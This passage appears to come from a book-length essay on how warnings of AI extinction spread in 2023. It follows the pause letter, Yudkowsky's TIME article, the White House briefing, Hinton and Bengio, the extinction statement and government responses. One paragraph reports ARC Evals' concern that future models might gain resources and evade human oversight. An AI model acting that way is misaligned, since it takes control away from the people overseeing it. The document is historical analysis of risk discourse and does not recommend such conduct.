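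Tegmark's Future of Life Institute responded with a letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and warned of "profound risks to society and humanity".

The letter is dated March 22 but became news a week later. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, shared it on the effective altruism forum in the early hours of March 29, and Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported it in Fortune at 6:34 that morning, New York time. *The Overton Window widens* collected mainstream articles on AI risk on March 23, before the letter was in the news, so the letter's publicity can't explain them.

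More than 1,100 people had signed by the time of Kahn's story. The total passed 2,000 within days and stood at 27,565 on May 5. These numbers measure support, and no readership figure is available. The early counts are unreliable because they included fake signatures. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported fake signatures in the names of Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, and Xi Jinping, the president of China. The institute then began verifying names.

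TIME published Yudkowsky's reply at 6:01 that evening, less than twelve hours after Kahn's story. MIRI says the article was TIME's highest-traffic page for a week. This is the best evidence of how widely any blunt warning was read that spring, though it comes from Yudkowsky's own institute and doesn't include a number of readers. Other outlets treated the article as news. Business Insider, for example, ran a story on the researcher who wanted to "shut it all down".

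### What Yudkowsky asked for

Yudkowsky began *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* by granting that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected everyone who had signed the letter calling for it. He had not signed because he thought its signatories understated the danger and asked for too little. They had written about AI that competes with humans, but he was worried about what happens once AI is smarter than humans. He expected that the most likely result of building such a system, under anything like current conditions, was the death of everyone on Earth, and he specified that he did not mean a remote possibility.

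Yudkowsky argued for a much longer halt because he thought humanity would get only one attempt. Engineers in other fields learn from their failures, but if the first superhuman AI has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to learn anything, so the safety work has to succeed in advance. The field had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023. He thought that making a superhuman system safe, in the minimal sense that it would not kill literally everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. That would be at least thirty years, compared with the six-month pause proposed in the letter.

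He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, with no exemption for governments or militaries. States would shut down the biggest clusters of GPUs, the chips that do this work, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted the others to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Yudkowsky did not expect politicians to agree unless they realized that business as usual would kill their own children.

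This was the whole blunt message, and it now had a mass audience.

One advantage of Yudkowsky's larger demand was that it would have been odd to suspect him of trying to help a company, since none stood to gain from the shutdown of every large cluster. The letter was more open to that suspicion. A LessWrong commenter had noticed that many readers of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, distrusted it because it looked like an attempt by the losers of a race to hold back the winner. Musk, its most famous signatory, had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms.

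The demand also alarmed some of his allies. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* objected that a prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit to pre-emptive military strikes, even against nuclear powers. The commenter thought it was time to get serious about rejecting moral reasoning that leads to crazy-sounding acts.

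One passage in Yudkowsky's TIME article complicates the idea that his bluntness moved the window. Friends had recently told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing about extinction risk, tended to respond, "maybe we should not build AGI, then." He wrote that this gave him a tiny flash of hope after twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously. He thought people who reacted so sanely deserved to hear how bad the situation was. If his friends were right, some of the public was receptive before the article appeared, and that was one reason he wrote it so bluntly.

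### Laughter at the White House

The next afternoon, a reporter quoted the article to President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records the exchange. Peter Doocy of Fox News told her that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks in AI and wanted the government to regulate it, and he asked whether it would. She gave the ordinary answer that the administration had released a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous October and that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

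Doocy next cited a MIRI expert, whom he did not name, as having written that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The transcript marks laughter, and Jean-Pierre laughed too, telling him his delivery was quite something. Doocy said it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She returned to the comprehensive process, which she mentioned five times in total. When he asked if Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, she replied that the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and soon afterwards she thanked him for the drama. The next reporter, asking about an American detained in Russia, apologized for raising "a little more serious topic".

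No other event that spring connected a blunt warning so directly to a political setting. There is no viewing figure for the briefing, but the clip spread, and outlets covered it differently. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* treated it as a policy story and quoted Yudkowsky at some length, including his insistence that he did not mean a remote chance. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* presented it as comedy. Asher's (2023) *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, in the Independent, also led with the laughter. A commenter on the effective altruism forum compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, the 2021 film in which officials and television hosts brush off astronomers who have discovered a comet heading for Earth.

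The transcript supports fairly well the reading that extinction arrived at the White House as a joke rather than as a serious subject. Nobody laughed when Doocy asked about the letter. The laughter began with Yudkowsky's sentence, and Jean-Pierre's reply to it added no policy to what she had already said about the letter. The policy she had mentioned then predated ChatGPT, and she described its purpose as building safety, civil rights and civil liberties into AI systems.

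However, Jean-Pierre never called the claim false or the question improper. Everyone was already laughing, so she could have dismissed it without political risk, but she said that the administration understood the concerns behind the letter. Yudkowsky's sentence is also probably why anyone remembers the exchange, since a question about a letter and an answer about a blueprint would be unlikely to have made a headline in London.

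On March 30, 2023, extinction was partly within the Overton window, in the loose sense of the term. A reporter could raise it at the White House if he was willing to joke about it.

### Did the letter make it safe to speak?

Tegmark has said that he never expected the labs to stop. Six months after the letter, he told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that there had been a lot of pent-up anxiety among people who kept quiet for fear of "being branded Luddite scaremongers". He said his main goal was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. In June, Musk told a conference in France that he hadn't thought anyone would agree to a pause either, but had wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one (Fortune, 2023).

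There is some independent support for the claim that the pause letter was only meant to start a conversation, although people whose demand has failed have an obvious reason to say so afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes an online debate about pausing AI whose organizers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause itself. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare before training their next big models anyway, so the pause would have changed little. On this account, the letter was a watered-down compromise, and people signed it to express support for one or another of the positions behind it.

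Tegmark's explanation describes a permission effect. It can be tested by checking whether the people who spoke up had already been worried but kept quiet, and whether they spoke up because others had.

The rise from 1,100 signatures to more than 27,000 in five weeks fits Kuran's model, in which each person who comes forward makes it easier for the next to do so. But any petition that gets news coverage could grow this way. Musk, the most famous signatory, is not evidence for the model, because he had been calling AI an existential threat since 2014 and needed nobody's permission. Yoshua Bengio is a more relevant case. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) reports that he co-signed on March 29, the day the letter made news. But someone of his standing who signs that early is giving others permission more than relying on theirs.

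Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with helping to normalize the expression of deep fears about AI, and notes that voters began repeatedly telling pollsters they were concerned. Tegmark also cites polls, including one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. But polls are the wrong evidence for normalization, because people answer them in private. In the Pittsburgh experiment, news of Trump's local win changed what people did in public but not their private choices. If more people expressed worry in private, then either more people had become worried or the subject was more on their minds. Either change would be different from a permission effect, though possibly a bigger achievement.

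The best evidence from those weeks concerns people whose job is to ask questions. Roose's February column had been about manipulation, but after the letter came out, he and his co-host Casey Newton interviewed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on their podcast and asked him directly about the letter and long-term risk. *Widening Overton Window*, a LessWrong discussion from the same days, mentions the exchange. An interviewer who might have felt foolish asking a chief executive about the end of the world could now ask about a document in the news with a thousand signatures. Tegmark says that politicians, too, suddenly felt "so comfortable asking questions about this".

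If the signatures reflect a permission effect, it came from the open letter, the milder of the two messages. Signing a vague letter alongside a Turing Award winner such as Bengio carried little risk. Yudkowsky's article had no place for others to sign, and it came out after the first 1,100 signatures, so it can't explain them.

The article may have helped attract the next 26,000 signatures. A six-month pause looks moderate next to airstrikes on data centres, and a movement's most extreme members sometimes increase support for its moderates in this way. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. It can also work in reverse, when the extremists make the moderates look bad by association. The signature counts are consistent with either effect, because they don't show how many people would have signed without the article. Finding that out would have required asking the signatories at the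 time.

### The charge of distraction

The best-known attack on the letter came on March 31 from researchers whose work it cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models. In a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations. Mitchell also told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

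The four researchers' objection concerned responsibility as well as attention, though people often reduce it to the claim that every minute spent on extinction is lost to biased software. The summary published with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, attributes the harms of AI to what people and corporations do when they deploy it. Regulators should therefore concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. A warning about powerful digital minds shifts the blame from the company to the machine. Mitchell said that the letter's account of AI benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute. The institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave it about €3.5 million.

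The letter was a hedged message. It asked for a temporary pause and avoided any flat prediction of death, yet within three days four prominent researchers accused its signatories of fearmongering. This somewhat supports the defenders of blunt messaging, because if a mild warning draws the same accusation as a blunt one, speakers gain less from hedging than they might hope. A Swedish newspaper had already printed a version of the accusation in February.

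In the short run, the letter also drew some attention to its critics and to present harms. Reuters, Fox Business and PC Gamer all reported the critics' objections within days, and at least two of those outlets do not regularly cover debates about labour practices in AI. Researchers later ran experiments to test whether extinction warnings make people care less about present harms in general.

### What people on LessWrong thought was happening

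LessWrong's readers had followed the argument about AI extinction for years, so they were well placed to notice a change and strongly inclined to welcome one. On the day of the TIME article, a commenter who planned to sign the letter described a significant change over "the past few weeks" in what it seemed possible to talk about. By this account, the shift began before both the letter and the article, in the period of Bing, the Bankless interview and GPT-4. Another reader had just received a link to the article from a very non-technical friend, who knew the reader had always been a bit worried about that sort of thing. A third doubted that a wider audience would truly absorb the message, since even LessWrong had not fully absorbed it.

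*Widening Overton Window* began with a list of that week's events: coverage of the letter, the TIME article, Yudkowsky's appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast, remarks by members of Congress and the question at the White House. The opening post's question was how best to capitalize on "this sudden attention". The post contained no analysis of which event had caused which.

The replies were more anxious than triumphant. One person recalled that public discussion of Covid had seemed fairly sensible in the first months, before it became politicized, and thought this opening might close the same way. Someone else urged every organisation with academic credentials to use its influence at once, before another group took over the story or the 2024 election poisoned it. One writer feared that Congress would pass something useless and that everyone would forget about the subject "once the shock-value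 of GPT wears off". That writer evidently thought the chatbot had attracted the attention and campaigners were benefiting from it.

At least one participant welcomed the attention but rejected the blunt message. This commenter wanted AI regulated as soon as possible and appreciated the letter, though it seemed flimsy and vague, but called Yudkowsky's fear of runaway intelligence an ungrounded distraction from immediate harms. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky's warning, replying that ARC Evals, an independent group that had tested GPT-4 with OpenAI's cooperation, was worried about something similar. The group had written in its account of the tests that it was becoming harder to rule out that future models might gain resources and evade human oversight on their own.

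### What belongs to the article

Tegmark's institute defined the pause in its letter by reference to GPT-4. Yudkowsky wrote his article as a reply to the letter, and TIME published it while the letter was in the news. Without GPT-4, the letter would have had no obvious threshold and probably much less urgency. It's also hard to see why TIME would have run an article called "Shut it All Down" that week if the letter hadn't come out.

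Much less depended on the article than on the letter. Bengio and the first 1,100 signatories did not need the article to sign the letter, and Gebru and her colleagues were responding to the letter. Doocy's first question at the White House was also about the letter. But the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) overstates the letter's role in saying that it "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", since Roose's column and the Bankless interview had both appeared more than a month before it.

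The article topped TIME's traffic for a week, drew news coverage and was the source of the most memorable sentence of the White House briefing. It probably helped Yudkowsky get more interview invitations. He spent four hours with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who tried to come up with reasons why AI might not kill everyone, and a commenter under *Eliezer on the Lunar Society podcast* was pleased to see him on "a real media blitz tour". No audience figures from that spring are available for these interviews, and because Bankless had invited him before he wrote for TIME, some of them might have happened without the article.

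If TIME had turned the article down, the letter would still have been published and fought over, and someone would still have asked about regulating AI at the White House, but probably not about everyone on Earth dying.

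## Scientists, company heads and governments take up the subject, May to December 2023

On May 1, 2023, the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton, 75, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks that made systems like ChatGPT possible. A month earlier, people in the White House briefing room had laughed at Yudkowsky's sentence about everyone on Earth dying. Hinton said he was now getting a request to talk every two minutes, and Fortune (2023) reported that he would share his views with Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House.

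That contrast is the main appeal of the rival explanation that trusted messengers moved the Overton window. On this view, people judge a frightening claim mostly by who makes it. Ministers took up the risk of extinction because eminent scientists had, and the blunt warnings of less eminent people had little effect or were counterproductive. But something must have convinced the scientists, and if it was the blunt warnings, or if those warnings gave them the courage to speak, the rival explanation doesn't refute the attention defense.

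### What changed Hinton's mind

In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), an interview that began ten minutes after the news broke, Hinton said he had always more or less ignored the possibility that AI would wipe out humanity, but now thought there was a significant chance of it. He said the turning point was PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny.

The joke mattered because Hinton had, by his own account, spent 49 of his 50 years in the field believing that the brain was the best thing there was and that computer models were feeble imitations. PaLM made him think that digital intelligence might be better. Thousands of copies of one model can study different material and immediately share what they learn with all the others, while people have to teach each other slowly, in sentences.

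Hinton attributes his change of mind to a machine other than ChatGPT. In a 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that ChatGPT changed things for the general population, while he changed when he saw the advantages of digital minds. He also said that other people had recognized the danger twenty years before and that he had been slow. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, from late 2023, he called himself a latecomer to risks that others had discussed much more. He doesn't say in any of these interviews that the people who warned earlier persuaded him. In the 2025 interview he called Yudkowsky's certainty extreme, and said the same of Yann LeCun's confidence that people will stay in control.

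The spring's most famous warnings also came too late to have changed Hinton's mind. CBS published an interview with him on March 25, four days before the pause letter became news and before TIME ran Yudkowsky's article. According to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, a forum post that transcribes the exchange, the interviewer asked about the chances of AI wiping out humanity and told him he could just laugh the question off. Hinton laughed, then said it was "not inconceivable". Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that he also told Google in March that he had decided to leave. He could, however, have heard Yudkowsky's argument at any time in the previous two decades.

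Hinton's resignation from Google, for which he gave his age as one reason, freed him to speak in May. He told Lazarus that people who work for an organisation inevitably censor themselves, even if nobody tells them what to say. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that he hadn't signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticize Google or other companies before he had resigned. (In a later correction, reproduced in a comment under a forum post by DM, he objected to the suggestion that he had left in order to criticize Google and said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company.) His earlier silence resembles the permission effect, but in the terms of Kuran's model, his own view, *x*, had changed, and the apparent size of the opposition, *S*, had little to do with it.

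The older warnings may have reached Hinton, without his noticing, through Ilya Sutskever, his former student and then OpenAI's chief scientist. Hinton told Lazarus that he talked regularly with Sutskever, who was "quite concerned". Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that Sutskever attended a workshop in 2015 run by the rationalist movement, the community around LessWrong. The evidence for this influence is thin. If it did happen, the credit would go to years of argument among specialists rather than to telling a mass audience that everyone will die.

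Hinton also did not ask for what Yudkowsky had asked for. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that two days after the Times article, Hinton told a conference it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect that to happen, given the competition between companies and between countries. He said he wished he had a simple solution to push. When Lazarus pressed him for a probability, he first refused, then said that someone who understands very little about two possibilities should put each at 50 percent.

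### Bengio's two steps

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, signed the pause letter on the day it made news. In his post *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion. Many readers misunderstood what his signature meant. Most of the post is about disinformation, concentrated power and companies cutting corners to compete. He wrote that harmful autonomous systems were worth studying, but he distanced himself from much of the writing on existential risk. He answered a question about science fiction by pointing to discrimination and military drones.

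By August Bengio had gone much further. His *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* is the fullest account any leading scientist wrote that year of changing his mind. It starts with his review of a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on keeping control of machines smarter than people. Bengio understood the argument intellectually but still believed AI research was on a good course, because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away.

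When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then showed progress at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. This progress had apparently required little new except more computing power and data. He also thought his own research program might close the remaining gap. His estimate for human-level AI fell to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He read more widely about AI safety only after this, and he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

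Bengio told WNYC Studios that the rapid rise of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 prompted the pause letter. TIME describes his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and says it took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

Bengio's account therefore credits both the models and the warnings. Russell's argument alone did not change what he did, but after the models frightened him, he learned from arguments about control what to fear. A defender of blunt messaging can fairly say that someone had to work out those arguments beforehand, but the one Bengio names came from a professor's carefully reasoned book. In the same essay, he comes close to rejecting the blunt message, which was supposed to embolden people like him, when he writes that "expressing certainty of upcoming doom" is incompatible with an open mind.

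Bengio describes a different barrier to speaking from the one in the permission effect. In October, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023) discussed taboos among AI researchers with him, so ridicule may also have played a part. But in his own essay, the difficulty is that researchers who accept the danger have to ask whether their life's work was a mistake, and other people's boldness does little to make that easier.

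Both men might misremember what changed their minds. Scientists like to think that evidence moved them, and neither would gain much by crediting an essayist in TIME. Still, each names particular machines and describes abilities he had not expected. If they are right, the new models were part of the reason these trusted messengers spoke out, and the two main rivals to the attention defense are two stages of one explanation.

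### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the extinction statement on May 30. The one-sentence statement reads that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

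The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept the statement short on purpose. He told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that a longer text can lose its core message and that people might object to small details. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) adds that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it, and quotes Hendrycks as not wanting to push a menu of 30 interventions. Altman had faulted the pause letter for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed, but he signed this statement, which also lacked technical nuance and did not call for a pause.

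Hendrycks chose the word "extinction" just as deliberately. In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Heaven quotes him saying that "existential risk" would have worked like a Rorschach test, in which each person sees something different in the inkblots. The organizers wrote "extinction" so that nobody would think they meant an economic crash, even though many of them worried about other things too.

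Defenders of blunt messaging had been recommending this choice of word. In May 2023, saying "extinction" posed so little risk to their reputations that the heads of the three companies and two Turing Award winners signed the statement. They would probably not have signed if the people who hedged had been right to expect ridicule.

Otherwise the statement was mild. It claimed that a risk exists and deserves priority, which someone who puts the odds at 1% can sign as comfortably as someone who puts them at 99%. Unlike Yudkowsky's article, it made no flat prediction and proposed no remedy. Meyer thought the lack of detail was a large part of what attracted Altman and his peers, because the statement advertised the power of their technology without limiting their future options.

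The statement is good evidence that speakers could safely name extinction as the outcome, and it suggests that naming the remedy would have lost them signatures. It is harder to say whether the blunt warnings of February and March had made the word acceptable. A radical flank effect could have worked in the two months between the TIME article and the statement, because signatories could point to somebody far more extreme. But Hendrycks gave clarity as the reason for using the word, and Hinton's resignation, which came between the article and the statement, could also have made it more acceptable.

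The company heads may have needed no persuading to take up the subject. Habryka, in a passage quoted by Freethink, says ideas from LessWrong had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, and that DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg directly credited Yudkowsky for his decision to work on AGI. Habryka was boasting and may have exaggerated. If he is even half right, Yudkowsky's circle helped put extinction on the agenda of 2023 through the engineers it had been arguing with since the 2000s, even though the movement's aim was to stop what those engineers were building.

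### What politicians cited

Government attention to AI was already rising. On May 4 Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials said the subject was both near-term and long-term risks, Fortune (2023) reported. News of the meeting came out within two days of Hinton's resignation, so he is unlikely to have prompted it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* reports that Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office until February, thought "the chatbot moment" had made AI a national and international conversation.

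On May 16 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the pause letter. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs in his answer. Marcus pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, and Altman replied that the industry could do significant harm to the world.

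The hearing is awkward evidence for both sides of this dispute. One senator quoted a flat statement about the end of humanity that Altman, the head of the leading AI company, had made in 2015, and could not quite believe that Altman meant it literally. Another senator, John Kennedy, was blunter. Without naming a source, he asked the witnesses to assume that some people in AI might kill everyone with it, on purpose or by accident. When Fortune (2023) mentioned the hearing two days later, it cited Altman's view that AI might benefit from more regulation.

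The British government moved further and faster. On May 24, six days before Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement, they met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street, and the official account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. After the statement came out, Sunak said the government was looking at the question very carefully, and in early June he announced a summit on AI safety. The last item in Nerlich's collection of British newspaper articles was a Times headline about the United States joining Sunak's summit to rein in "existential" AI risk. Around the same time, many papers reported a remark by Sunak's adviser that AI could become powerful enough within two years to kill many people.

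One British appointment is a better case for blunt warnings than anything in Washington. In April the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in what he called the race to God-like AI, which he said could bring about the obsolescence or destruction of the human race. According to Freethink, he said the essay was the most read story on the newspaper's website that day. In June the government made him chairman of its new AI taskforce, so his warning and his call for a slowdown had not kept him out of public office.

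In a speech on October 26, shortly before the summit, Sunak said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the extinction statement in full, but told people not to lose sleep over the risk. He also announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. It still exists, now called the AI Security Institute.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It mentioned problems of control but did not contain the word "extinction". By then, critics of the extinction warnings were also being heard at the highest level. In London on the first day, Harris acknowledged that people use "existential" for threats to humanity as a whole, then asked whether losing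 health cover to a faulty algorithm was not existential for the patient.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement on September 13 in her annual address to the European Parliament. She attributed it to leading experts, academics and people in the industry, then proposed an international scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change. The Commission had proposed the European Union's AI law in 2021, and it was already well advanced.

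On December 6, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on alignment and doomsday scenarios and asked the participants for their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. The term came from the same online circles as Yudkowsky's essays. Schumer cited no particular warning, but Malo Bourgon attended as chief executive of MIRI, where a researcher had written a sentence that was treated as a joke at the White House eight months earlier.

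Sunak and von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement, and Blumenthal quoted Altman. None of them quoted Yudkowsky. This favors the view that trusted messengers had more influence, but politicians choose carefully whom to cite. A minister who had been shaken by a podcast would still quote eminent scientists in a speech. The citations are therefore good evidence of which message politicians could use in office, but weaker evidence of what made them start to worry.

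Between March and December, the window moved a long way in the loose sense but much less in Overton's sense. Governments accepted testing, an institute and more meetings, but no leader at Bletchley proposed the halt that Yudkowsky had asked for.

### Private opinion

In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, using the exact wording of the extinction statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% agreed with it. The poll can't show how far opinion had moved, although people on both sides have treated it as a sign of that, because the statement was less than two months old and no earlier poll could have used it. In 2024 a student association put the same wording to 273 Harvard undergraduates, and about 40% agreed. The lower figure doesn't show a decline, because the two polls surveyed different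 groups of people.

The question was also easy to say yes to, because respondents only had to agree or disagree with a single sentence. They did not have to say what they would give up for this priority, or rank it against inflation or health care. Still, the 70% result shows that most voters did not find the idea absurd when it was put to them plainly. The safety experts who thought extinction was too weird for the public were wrong about that by the summer of 2023, and may have been wrong for years.

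A better comparison exists for AI researchers, who were surveyed both before and after ChatGPT's release. In a large 2023 survey, they estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kestin and Soares report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered that version of the question. The median answer to the same question was also 5% in an earlier round of the survey, in the summer of 2022.

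ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter, the TIME article, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement all came between the two rounds, yet the median answer did not change. Some researchers may have become much more worried while others became less so, and the two rounds had different respondents. Even so, this is roughly what the permission effect predicts. Researchers' private estimates were already high enough to be alarming in 2022, and the change in 2023 was that more of them said so in public. Hinton and Bengio, who did change their minds, would then be the exceptions.

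The survey supports part of the defenders' case. As Max Tegmark said, there was a silence to break, but the survey doesn't show who broke it.

### Panic, meme and monster mask

By June, TIME had put "The End of Humanity" on its cover, and journalists were writing about the coverage itself. Heaven wrote that the Overton window had shifted and that once-extreme views were now mainstream talking points, and he quoted people who thought this was a mistake. LeCun called the doom talk "preposterously ridiculous". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said there was no more evidence for existential risk than there had been in 1950, and that "ghost stories are contagious". Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data and Society saw the doom talk as a way of skimming over the harms AI was already causing.

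Others compared the warnings with older scares. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* presents them as a recycled technology panic. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the population bomb, peak oil and other predicted catastrophes that never arrived. A record of false alarms is a reason for doubt, but this list is not careful. It includes a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and contrasts it with the 7 million deaths attributed to Covid-19. That pandemic began within months of the prediction, and estimates based on excess deaths are much higher than the official count.

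The company heads' signatures gave critics a further argument. Emily Bender, the linguist who had attacked the pause letter, compared the industry to a *Scooby-Doo* villain shouting about a monster to distract everyone from its own conduct, and she wanted people to pull off the mask. Critics could not plausibly have said this of Yudkowsky's shutdown demand, which would have ruined the companies. Eminent signatories made the warning more credible to ministers but less credible to people who distrusted the signatories. Hendrycks, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *What You May Have Missed #30*, more flatteringly compared the warning to the one atomic scientists gave the world about their own invention.

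Freethink's article sets out the charge of panic most fully. Its writer, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, blames the appetite for bad news and the money behind the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which she says reporters seldom mentioned. She also gives some of the best evidence that blunt warnings drew readers. A Guardian journalist reported that a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its companion on best cases. The headline of the worst-case piece quoted Yudkowsky on everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second.

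Weiss-Blatt and the defenders of blunt messaging agree about much of what happened. Both think a small, determined group made the world take a fringe idea seriously, but they disagree about whether that was good. Skeptics who say ChatGPT would have had the same effect without the group disagree with both. Fast Company Middle East combines the two explanations, saying that the chatbot created the anxiety and that effective altruists, who badly needed good publicity after their patron Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, used it. The word "panic" also overstates the amount of coverage, since extinction remained a minor theme.

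Defenders answered that a danger can be real even if stories about it are popular. Bengio wrote that nuclear power and spaceflight had been science fiction too, and recalled a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard over how to be conservative about a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi gave it about a 10% chance and wanted to play it down, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio had addressed the charge of distraction in his post about the pause letter, where he argued for weighing all risks, near and distant, by their size and probability. The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed the extinction statement, even though AI risk competed with climate change for attention. He told Meyer that after watching the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, he was always hopeful that it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

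John Mecklin, who edits the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, told Columbia Journalism Review that the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the downsides of AI seriously and begin building ways to manage it. By the end of 2023, Britain had an institute to do some of that work. The prime minister who created it used the word "extinction" when justifying it, but did not call for shutting anything down.

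## People who say the 2023 warnings recruited them

John Sherman, a former television news reporter from Baltimore, came across Yudkowsky's TIME article online in March 2023. He describes himself as an optimist to his core and a lover of technology, but says the article "changed my perspective on everything". By that autumn he had started "For Humanity", a podcast devoted only to the threat of human extinction from AI. Brockel Press' *John Sherman’s For Humanity* (2023), a friend's record of his account, uses the article's line about everyone on Earth dying as a headline.

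If the attention defense is right, there should be people like Sherman. He read the bluntest warning of the spring, says it changed his outlook, and acted on it in public within about eight months. His podcast passed the warning on to people outside the field, who are his intended audience according to Consistently Candid's *John Sherman on the psychological experience of learning about x-risk*. A recruit with a broadcaster's skills may help the cause more than many people who only sign a petition.

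Sherman also mentions that he read the article after GPT-4's release, though he doesn't call the release a cause. A reader who had just seen what GPT-4 could do may still have found the article easier to believe than he would have two years earlier.

The hosts of Bankless are a weaker case, because Yudkowsky's blunt warning in their interview frightened them but they did not leave cryptocurrency to work on AI risk. Ryan Sean Adams told listeners in his introduction to the interview that he was "leaving this episode shaken". The show issued a digital collectible of the episode, with artwork generated from a passage in which Yudkowsky says that the first powerful AI will kill everybody. According to Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die*, a tenth of the proceeds went to MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute.

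### The founders of the pause groups

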